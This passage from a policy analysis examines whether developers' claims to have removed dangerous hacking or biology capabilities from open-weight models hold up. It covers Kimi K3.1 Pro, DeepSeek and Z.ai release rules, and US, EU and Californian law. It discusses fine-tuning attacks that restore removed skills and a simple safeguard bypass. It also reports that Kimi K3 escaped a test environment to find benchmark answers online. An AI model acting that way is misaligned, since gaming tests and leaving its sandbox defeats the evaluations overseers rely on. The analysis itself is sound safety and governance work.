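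The unfiltered version would also have met Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own test. Filtering did move K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, to slightly behind it. The comparison with other open models is more relevant to marginal risk, so this counts in Moonshot's favour. But if the test had 21 tasks, the model's rank depended on a single task in either direction.

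Not all other open-weight developers consider such a comparison enough. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, which makes the Inkling models, says that finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is important but not sufficient. It recommends widening access in stages, with evidence at each stage. Moonshot waited 12 days between launching the model and publishing the weights, but it had set that deadline in advance, regardless of what it might learn in the meantime.

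### How the claim fares against the five conditions

Judged as a claim of removal, Moonshot's claim fails the first condition, absence of the capability. By the company's own figures, the model solves 81 percent of a set of real exploit tasks.

There is no evidence either way on durability. Moonshot published no results from fine-tuning the model on security tasks, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what the company tried to weaken. Restoring it would certainly cost more than attacking the small Deep Ignorance models, which took $100 or less. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. A criminal group with money could rent the hardware, but it would have little reason to retrain the model when a few extra attempts with the released model might achieve as much.

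The condition of no outside supply looks even less likely to hold for hacking than for biology. Security researchers publish detailed descriptions of flaws, partly so that others can defend against them, and a user can give these descriptions to the model or let it search for them. Kimi models are good at looking things up. Constantin reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

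Moonshot's comparison has poor coverage because it uses only one kind of task, in which the model gets a hint about a flaw and writes an exploit for it. This leaves out finding unknown flaws and moving through a network after breaking in. The security company Irregular tested K3 on multi-stage attacks and on open-ended research against real targets. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as particularly effective at turning partial access into complete attack chains. The filtering may have affected those skills more than exploit writing, or not at all. Results also depend heavily on the choice of exploit test. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved full code execution in the 41 tasks of a government evaluation covered in TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*.

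By early December 2026, a month after the weights came out, no outsider appeared to have published a test of the removal claim. Moonshot had released a technical report for K3 but apparently none for K3.1 Pro. The one outside safety test was of the model's refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that a simple bypass raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.3 percent to as much as 99.4 percent, so refusals can't be relied on to block the hacking ability that the filtering left. The model isn't too large for outsiders to test, since Irregular ran its own copy of K3, which is just as large.

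Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the filtering. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it compared two versions built to the same recipe, named the stages at which it had removed data, and reported a result that made its own safeguard look only modestly effective. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, for the same comparison, which a government could easily request.

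Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, however, because Moonshot has published neither the test nor the unfiltered version. Moonshot has a good reason to withhold the unfiltered version, since it is the more dangerous of the two models. But anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can measure only how well it hacks, and has to take Moonshot's word for how much the filtering helped.

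## The release rules of DeepSeek and Z.ai

A removal claim is easier to judge when the developer has already said what tests a model must pass before its weights are released. Two Chinese developers published such rules in late 2026. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, published a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI in November, and DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December. DeepSeek reportedly lists removing a dangerous capability as one remedy for a model that is too risky to release, but press accounts mention no test of whether an attacker could restore the capability. Z.ai and Concordia AI call for that test, but their framework only makes recommendations.

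### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek's 12-page document summarises an internal policy. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the company had taken the file off its website by 4 December, though users had saved copies. The removal doesn't necessarily mean DeepSeek has dropped the policy.

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reports that, in each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

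DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and also publishes weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosted access and weight releases need separate approvals, so a model cleared for the website doesn't automatically qualify for download. Before publishing weights, the company also has to test the model with its service-level filters switched off, because those filters run on DeepSeek's servers and aren't part of the download.

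Testing the model without outside filters is better than testing only the hosted product. But the model can still refuse requests, and refusals can hide its capabilities, as they did with gpt-oss. If DeepSeek leaves refusals in place and counts them as wrong answers, it will underestimate what its model can do for someone who has the weights.

The question about inclination has a similar problem. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. That distinction makes sense for loss of control, where the concern is what the model does on its own. It matters much less for hacking, because an attacker can train a model to help even if it tends to refuse.

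### Three tiers

DeepSeek sorts each candidate model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest available open-weight model and the leading closed models. It does this separately for each area, so a model could be in the top tier for cyberattacks and the bottom tier for biology. The table combines the accounts by 刘 and by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
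|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | a red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a completed test without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | equal to or above the leading closed models | a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

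A red line marks an outcome the developer considers unacceptable. DeepSeek bases its red lines on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L3, the weights stay unpublished unless the residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) is far enough below the line. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment for this, according to ChinaTechNews, and sets no fixed numerical limits, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same results leave a sufficient margin.

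The boundaries between the tiers shift as other developers release models. If a careless developer publishes a very dangerous model, every DeepSeek model slightly weaker than that one falls into L1 and needs no red-line analysis. When a closed developer releases a stronger model, an unchanged DeepSeek candidate can drop from L3 to L2. It would still need a red-line analysis, but DeepSeek would no longer be explicitly required to record a margin.

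程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must cover a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That could catch a series of releases that each add little risk but together add a lot. However, an L1 release doesn't need the committee's approval, so it is unclear who would act on such an estimate.

### A model with its hacking data removed

DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the residual risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, changing the model version and removing dangerous capabilities among the possible next steps. This is a journalist's paraphrase, and the policy itself may be stricter. None of the press accounts mentions any proof that a removed capability is gone, or any attempt to restore it by fine-tuning.

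An example with invented scores shows why that would matter. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek's candidate scores 84, and the company can't show a safety margin. DeepSeek then retrains the model without the hacking data and repeats the test.

| Version tested | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 84 | L3 |
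| After a removal with a moderate effect | 70 | L2 |
| After a removal with a large effect | 55 | L1 |
| The version that scored 55, after an attacker retrains it | 82 | L3 |

The model that scored 55 can be released under the ordinary procedure if DeepSeek assigns the tier straight after the second test, but it stays at L3 if DeepSeek tries tampering with it first. The reported rules would require DeepSeek to switch off its service filters before testing, but that doesn't change the weights and wouldn't reveal how easily the hacking ability comes back. A removal that looks successful could therefore exempt a model from the scrutiny that might have shown the ability was easy to restore.

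The rules' one reported provision about durability requires DeepSeek, at L2, to prioritise safeguards that still work after release, which should favour filtered training data over refusals. But DeepSeek only has to prefer such safeguards, and the provision no longer applies once a removal has taken the model down to L1.

Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how little removal it might take to change a model's tier. On Moonshot's exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored between the unfiltered and released versions of Kimi. If V4.1-Flash were the strongest open-weight comparison and this test alone decided the tier, DeepSeek's rules would put the unfiltered version at L2 and the released one at L1. Because of a difference of perhaps two tasks, the model would no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. DeepSeek would presumably use more than one test, but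 any rule based on rank has this weakness when the leading open models score close together.

DeepSeek could fix this fairly easily by keeping a model in the tier it was in before the removal until a serious attempt to restore the capability has failed.

### What Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a companion to *Framework 2.0*, the source of DeepSeek's red lines, and adapts it for open-weight models near the frontier. DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with other models. Tse and colleagues instead ask developers to consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors combined exceed society's ability to withstand the harm.

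They give no formula for this, and the fourth factor is particularly hard to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the resilience of "the receiving society". A country whose hospitals install security updates within days might tolerate a model that would do great damage in a country where they take a year, but published weights reach every country at once.

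The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or by hosting the model while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release and evaluate the model again. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only others, such as hosting platforms and defenders, can limit the harm.

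The green zone condition is the most useful part of the framework for removal claims. The risk has to be broadly acceptable for the published model and for modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what an actor with resources comparable to their own could extract from the weights.

This is one reason they want lower capability thresholds for open weights than for closed models. If an open-weight model scores *c* at release and an attacker can raise that by *d*, its developer should compare *c + d* with the limit. In the invented example, retraining raised the score from 55 to 82, so *d* is 27. With a limit of 80, the model could score no more than 53 at release, and a removal that brought it down to 55 would miss that by 2 points. But *d* is hard to estimate, because a better attack may raise it after the weights are out.

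Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also want tests to cover other changes a user might make, such as deleting some weights, merging the model with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Developers should repeat the affected tests, they say, after any material change to the training data or release method. A developer that removes hacking data would therefore have to test the new version under adversarial fine-tuning.

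Like the researchers who attacked RMU, Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning has hidden dangerous knowledge without removing it. They consider filtering the training data one of the strongest defences available, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because an attacker who can't reactivate a capability can still teach it to the model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that filtering isn't a complete defence, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to filter out hacking. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards and reporting wider uncertainty about the remaining risk than for a closed model.

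### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the framework's example of choosing a release channel carefully. Z.ai said the model could help attackers as well as defenders, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

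By this account, Z.ai published the weights only after the evaluations were complete, whereas Moonshot had promised the K3.1 Pro weights by a fixed day. Z.ai's approach is better because a problem found in the evaluations can still stop the release. But the account is only a sentence long and comes from a document that Z.ai co-wrote. Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found, whether Z.ai changed anything as a result, or which findings would have stopped the release.

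Staging a release gives defenders time to repair their systems and the developer time to notice problems. It doesn't make the final weights harder to misuse. The GLM-5.3 release is therefore a useful precedent for scheduling a decision, but it is not evidence that anyone removed a capability.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

Under both sets of rules, the developer makes the final decision. At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people has to approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. 刘 reports that its members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it can invite outside experts. Some members therefore belong to teams that build the model or depend on its success. But according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, which should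 make it harder to hide a bad result.

Tse and colleagues recommend a third-party audit, with full access to the model, for any open-weight model that is more capable than the best closed models. They also want developers to publish evaluation data along with the weights so that other researchers can study the results.

DeepSeek promises a shorter public record. With each release, it will publish a model card confirming that it evaluated the model under the policy. The card will name the risk areas covered, give the reasons for publishing the model, and summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators. But ChinaTechNews reports no commitment to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. For an L3 model, the public might learn that the margin was sufficient without learning how large it was or which attacks DeepSeek had tried.

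Anyone can test weights once they are published, but by then it is too late to affect the release decision, so outsiders who want to test a model earlier need the developer to invite them. DeepSeek has shown some willingness to do this, since it commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4 Pro model, with results published in November. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek applies. It may well be the most qualified organisation for the job, but a government would probably want a second evaluator that did not help write the rules.

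Both documents are voluntary. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. A company can also change a policy it wrote itself. Such rules also do not solve the problem of what happens after release. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models in use are still underdeveloped.

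A ministry considering an unlearning claim from DeepSeek could ask for the internal record of the safety margin and the model's scores before unlearning, after it, and after an attempt to reverse it. The reported policy does not require the company to share any of these, or even to test whether the unlearning can be reversed.

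## The United States: federal testing and state law

American developers decide for themselves when to publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek and Z.ai do. No US law requires the government to approve the weights first. Federal agencies do test leading models, including Chinese open-weight ones, and California can seek penalties from a developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risks. No US authority appears to have accepted or rejected an unlearning claim as a ground for release, and there is no public record of a developer offering one for that purpose.

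### The 2024 decision to keep watching

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The order's definition of a dangerous model would have been useful for judging unlearning claims. It covered large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer couldn't take a model outside the definition by adding technical safeguards. If a few hours of fine-tuning restored a model's hacking skill, the model would probably have counted as dangerous, whatever its test scores at release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

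*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report, weighs three policies. The government could restrict publication, for example through bans, export controls or compulsory staged releases. It could monitor models and build the capacity to respond if one posed an unacceptable risk. Or it could leave developers alone, and perhaps promote open models through subsidies and procurement rules.

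NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, but would also slow safety research, might push talent abroad, and would do little good if other countries kept publishing similar weights. It added that restrictions based on specific benchmarks could miss important risks, which is the coverage problem again. Some commenters on NTIA's study also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, though legal scholars disagree about this.

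NTIA recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with risk thresholds and be ready to act. It accepted that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards and that the developer can't take the weights back. None of its three policies made release depend on proof that a capability was gone. This may be partly because RMU was then four months old and Łucki and colleagues had not yet published their attacks on it.

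Monitoring was a reasonable choice in 2024, when the best open models were much weaker. But with monitoring, the government learns about a dangerous model after the weights are out, so its response can affect only later releases.

### A review that leaves out open weights

Current federal policy dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Under its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review of a new model works like this:

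1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
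4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that this part of it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. If the reviewers found that a model could shut down a hospital network, they could warn the developer, but the order would not empower them to stop the release. The classified tests cover only hacking, so a developer that had filtered biology out of its training data would have no one to show the evidence to under this order.

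The White House completed the detailed framework in early August, as an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports a similar account from three unnamed people who spoke to POLITICO.

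The reported terms for closed models are fairly strict. Axios describes high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employee access during the review. A company could apparently avoid these terms by publishing the weights, even though it could then no longer withdraw the model.

The exemption may exist because the framework was never meant for the companies that make most of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about. That may explain why the framework exempts Moonshot and Alibaba, but not why it also exempts American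 open-weight developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests another motive in the same article, that the administration fears a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it fears Chinese competition.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials said on 4 August, the day they presented the framework to industry, that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains why that would be hard. Officials vetting a closed model can rely partly on its built-in safeguards, but attackers can strip those out of an open one. The standard for clearing an open model might therefore be prohibitively high, which would give a developer a strong reason to say that it had removed the dangerous capability itself.

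The classified tests would then matter a lot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It is also unknown whether the tests include any attempt to restore a capability by fine-tuning. If they don't, a developer could leave some hacking data out of training so that the model scores just below the threshold and avoids the review, much as a model could drop a tier under DeepSeek's reported rules.

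There is no public sign that the administration has ended the exemption. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

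Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and officials seem to have more influence than the order gives them. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes officials deciding which organisations could use new closed models and asking OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. The White House denies that it approves releases. A developer could raise a removal claim in such private talks without the public knowing, but no report mentions one, and the known cases all involve closed models.

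### Testing Kimi K3 before its release

Federal testers have examined open-weight models despite the exemption. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out, and NIST called it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which was a bigger advance. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it released the weights.

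The evaluators used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

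| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | far higher |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | no figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | no figure | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

The single complete attack is probably the most important result for a release decision. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it network access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The 0 of 41 result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 percent, and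 it covers flaws in only one program.

The evaluators also found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" exploits or attacks. They had switched off the external filters on the closed American models to test what those models could do, but K3 helped without any such step. An attacker would therefore have had little need to remove K3's refusals.

The evaluators had no removal claim to check, because Moonshot made one only for K3.1 Pro, three months later. The same tests could have measured K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability but not its tamper resistance, since the evaluators report no fine-tuning. They ran only some of their tests on the model they evaluated because of how it was hosted, a limitation that would disappear once they could download the weights.

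Neither institute could delay the release. The federal government's other options mostly concern what Americans do with a Chinese model after its release. Axios's August article on China lists several that officials had considered, including an advisory against using Chinese models, trade restrictions on their developers, and an order allowing American companies to host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A hosting company might cite a removal claim when giving this guarantee. But none of these measures would affect a criminal who downloads K3 and runs it on a private computer.

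### Export controls as a power to block

The federal government has one power that it has used to take models off the market. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for everyone that night. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

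The dispute was about whether a safeguard worked. The government said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's protections and obtain help with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor, already known to the government, and ones that other public models could find. This marginal-risk argument did not keep the models online. The case is the closest a US authority has come to ruling on the kind of evidence developers offer for releasing a model, although it involved neither open weights nor a removed capability.

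Commerce might be able to use the same power to stop a company from publishing weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, whereas it is unclear whether letting foreigners use a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce can also act by letter, without first consulting the public. If it told a developer that publishing a particular model required a licence, the developer would have to apply for one and could include evidence of removal in the application. This seems the most likely place in existing federal law for a removal claim to count.

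The legal obstacles are considerable. Export rules generally exempt software and technology that are already freely available, and President Biden's short-lived rule controlling model weights excluded open ones. Commerce would therefore have to argue that it can forbid publication, which would invite a First Amendment challenge. Harvard Law Review questions the order against Anthropic for imposing a licence requirement on the models themselves, and discusses whether Commerce could instead have added them to its list of controlled items. Just Security notes that the government disclosed neither the order nor its legal basis. A licence system run this way would also have no stated standard of evidence, so developers wouldn't know how many fine-tuning tests to submit.

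### The bill California vetoed

California came closer than the federal government to adopting a rule under which an unlearning claim could have mattered. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

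The ban also applied to "derivatives", which included copies that other people had fine-tuned. The original developer stopped being responsible only when someone fine-tuned the model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models took less than a two-millionth of that computing, about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The original developer would have remained responsible for the models produced by practically every attack that researchers have used to restore a removed capability.

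SB 1047 would also have required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of changes made after training. A developer could still have argued that it had removed a capability and that the remaining risk was reasonable, but it would have had to account for what other people could do to the weights. The bill created no permit, so nobody would have ruled on this argument in advance. The state's attorney general could have sued, and a court would have decided what was reasonable, perhaps after the harm had happened.

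Supporters of open models objected that no developer can foresee everything strangers might do with its weights, and that the bill would deter useful releases. The objection has some force, since the developer would have been answerable for modifications it could not control. But the bill required only reasonable care, and a developer can test for attacks that are obvious and need few resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that by covering only the largest and most expensive models it could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

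### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect in January 2026 and does not ban risky releases. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

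New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to test whether modifying a model could increase the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of this with rules modelled on California's.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
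|---|---|---|---|
| Status | vetoed in 2024 | in force since January 2026 | due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | yes | no | no |
| Duties concerning models that users have modified | yes | none specified | none specified |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes |

Neither surviving law specifically addresses what happens when users remove a safeguard. If a developer's own framework covers this, the developer would have to follow it, but a company could also write a framework that covers only the model as released. If outsiders restored a removed capability, the developer apparently would not have to report it as an incident under SB 53 unless someone was harmed.

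SB 53 also excludes some risks that matter for removal claims. A model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if substantially the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. This resembles a marginal-risk test, and it protects a developer from blame when a model repeats a textbook. However, it is unclear how a court would treat a model that explains and combines public material for an amateur.

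The leading open-weight models may fall outside both laws because their training used too little computation. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and the amended RAISE Act uses a similar threshold. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip-hours. Even if every chip had run constantly at its normal peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would have been roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would have needed some 160 trillion tokens of training to exceed the threshold, an unusually large amount, although its reinforcement learning would also count.

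### A false claim can be punished

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from the models it covers, or about how they manage those risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Such a developer would probably be breaking the law if it announced that a covered model could no longer help anyone build a biological weapon, but knew from its own tests that fine-tuning brought the ability back. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people outside management who have seen those tests.

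The prohibition has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who tried one weak attack, saw it fail and sincerely announced that the unlearning had worked might well qualify. The penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer. By the time the attorney general could prove a claim was false, the weights would have been public for months.

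US law currently has no regular process in which a removal claim could win permission to release open weights, because developers don't need permission. An export licence requirement could create one in a particular case, if the courts allowed it. Otherwise a removal claim would matter only after release, when California could penalise it as misleading or a court hearing a negligence case could treat the removal as evidence of care. This gives developers a reason to avoid precise claims. Stating the attack budget and the recovered score gives the attorney general something to disprove, so a developer can publish the same weights with less legal risk by saying only that it "takes biological risks seriously".

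## The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

In the European Union, the developer of a leading open-weight model has to explain to a regulator why the model's risks are acceptable, and can include a removal claim in that explanation. This goes further than US law, although the developer doesn't need the regulator's agreement before publishing the weights. The United Kingdom relies mostly on a government institute that tests models, and China relies on rules written mainly to control content.

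### Where the open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A provider is a company, based anywhere, that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, including by offering it for download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to businesses that build on the model, and appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. A provider that publishes its weights without charge under a genuinely free licence is exempt from all three duties, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

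The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. Broadly, this means that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The Commission justifies the exemption by citing open models' transparency and value for research. These are good reasons to reduce paperwork, since anyone can look up a published model's architecture, but they don't justify skipping a risk assessment, because publishing the weights makes misuse easier.

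The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still falls below it. A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro crosses it after training on about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and evaluate it, including with adversarial tests.

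Someone who fine-tunes a published model takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 1/600 of that limit. Practically nobody who restores a removed capability would become a provider. The original developer is therefore the only party with a duty to consider such attacks, and it has to do so before release.

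### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, or explain to the Commission how they comply by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments on safety and security. Signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy covers much the same areas.

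The Code lists data filtering first among its example safeguards, but its illustration is data that would teach a model bad habits, such as misreporting its own reasoning, rather than dangerous knowledge. The list doesn't mention unlearning. However, a recital encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical skills, which is the aim of both filtering and unlearning.

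A provider's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and the provider must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". For open weights, these two requirements together should rule out relying on refusals, on filters that run on the developer's servers, or on a removal that five texts can undo.

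The word "sufficiently" is the weak point, because the Code sets no attack budget for fine-tuning. In its rules on protecting unpublished weights from theft, the Code does describe an attacker comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A regulator could reasonably use that budget for tampering tests. The attacks on RMU and the Deep Ignorance models cost a tiny fraction of it.

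Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model before release. These evaluators should get enough computing power and time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most risks. Where appropriate, they should also get access to the model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version could matter a great deal for removal claims, because an evaluator of K3.1 Pro would have good grounds under the Code to ask Moonshot for the unfiltered version and repeat the company's comparison.

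The requirement for outside evaluation has two exceptions. A provider that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none can go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. A provider can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. That comparison depends partly on quick benchmarks, so a removal that lowers the scores could help a provider avoid closer testing, as with DeepSeek's tiers.

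The Code partly guards against this, because the exception applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Publishing the new model's weights plainly introduces such a difference if the earlier model was closed, but the exception is easier to claim if the earlier model was also open.

### Using a removal claim in Brussels

A provider could first make its unlearning claim when it notifies the European Commission of its model. It may argue then that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite its large training run, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, all the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission also accepts later requests to reassess models.

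A company that had filtered biology out of its training data could try this argument, but it should normally fail because the model might still be excellent at hacking.

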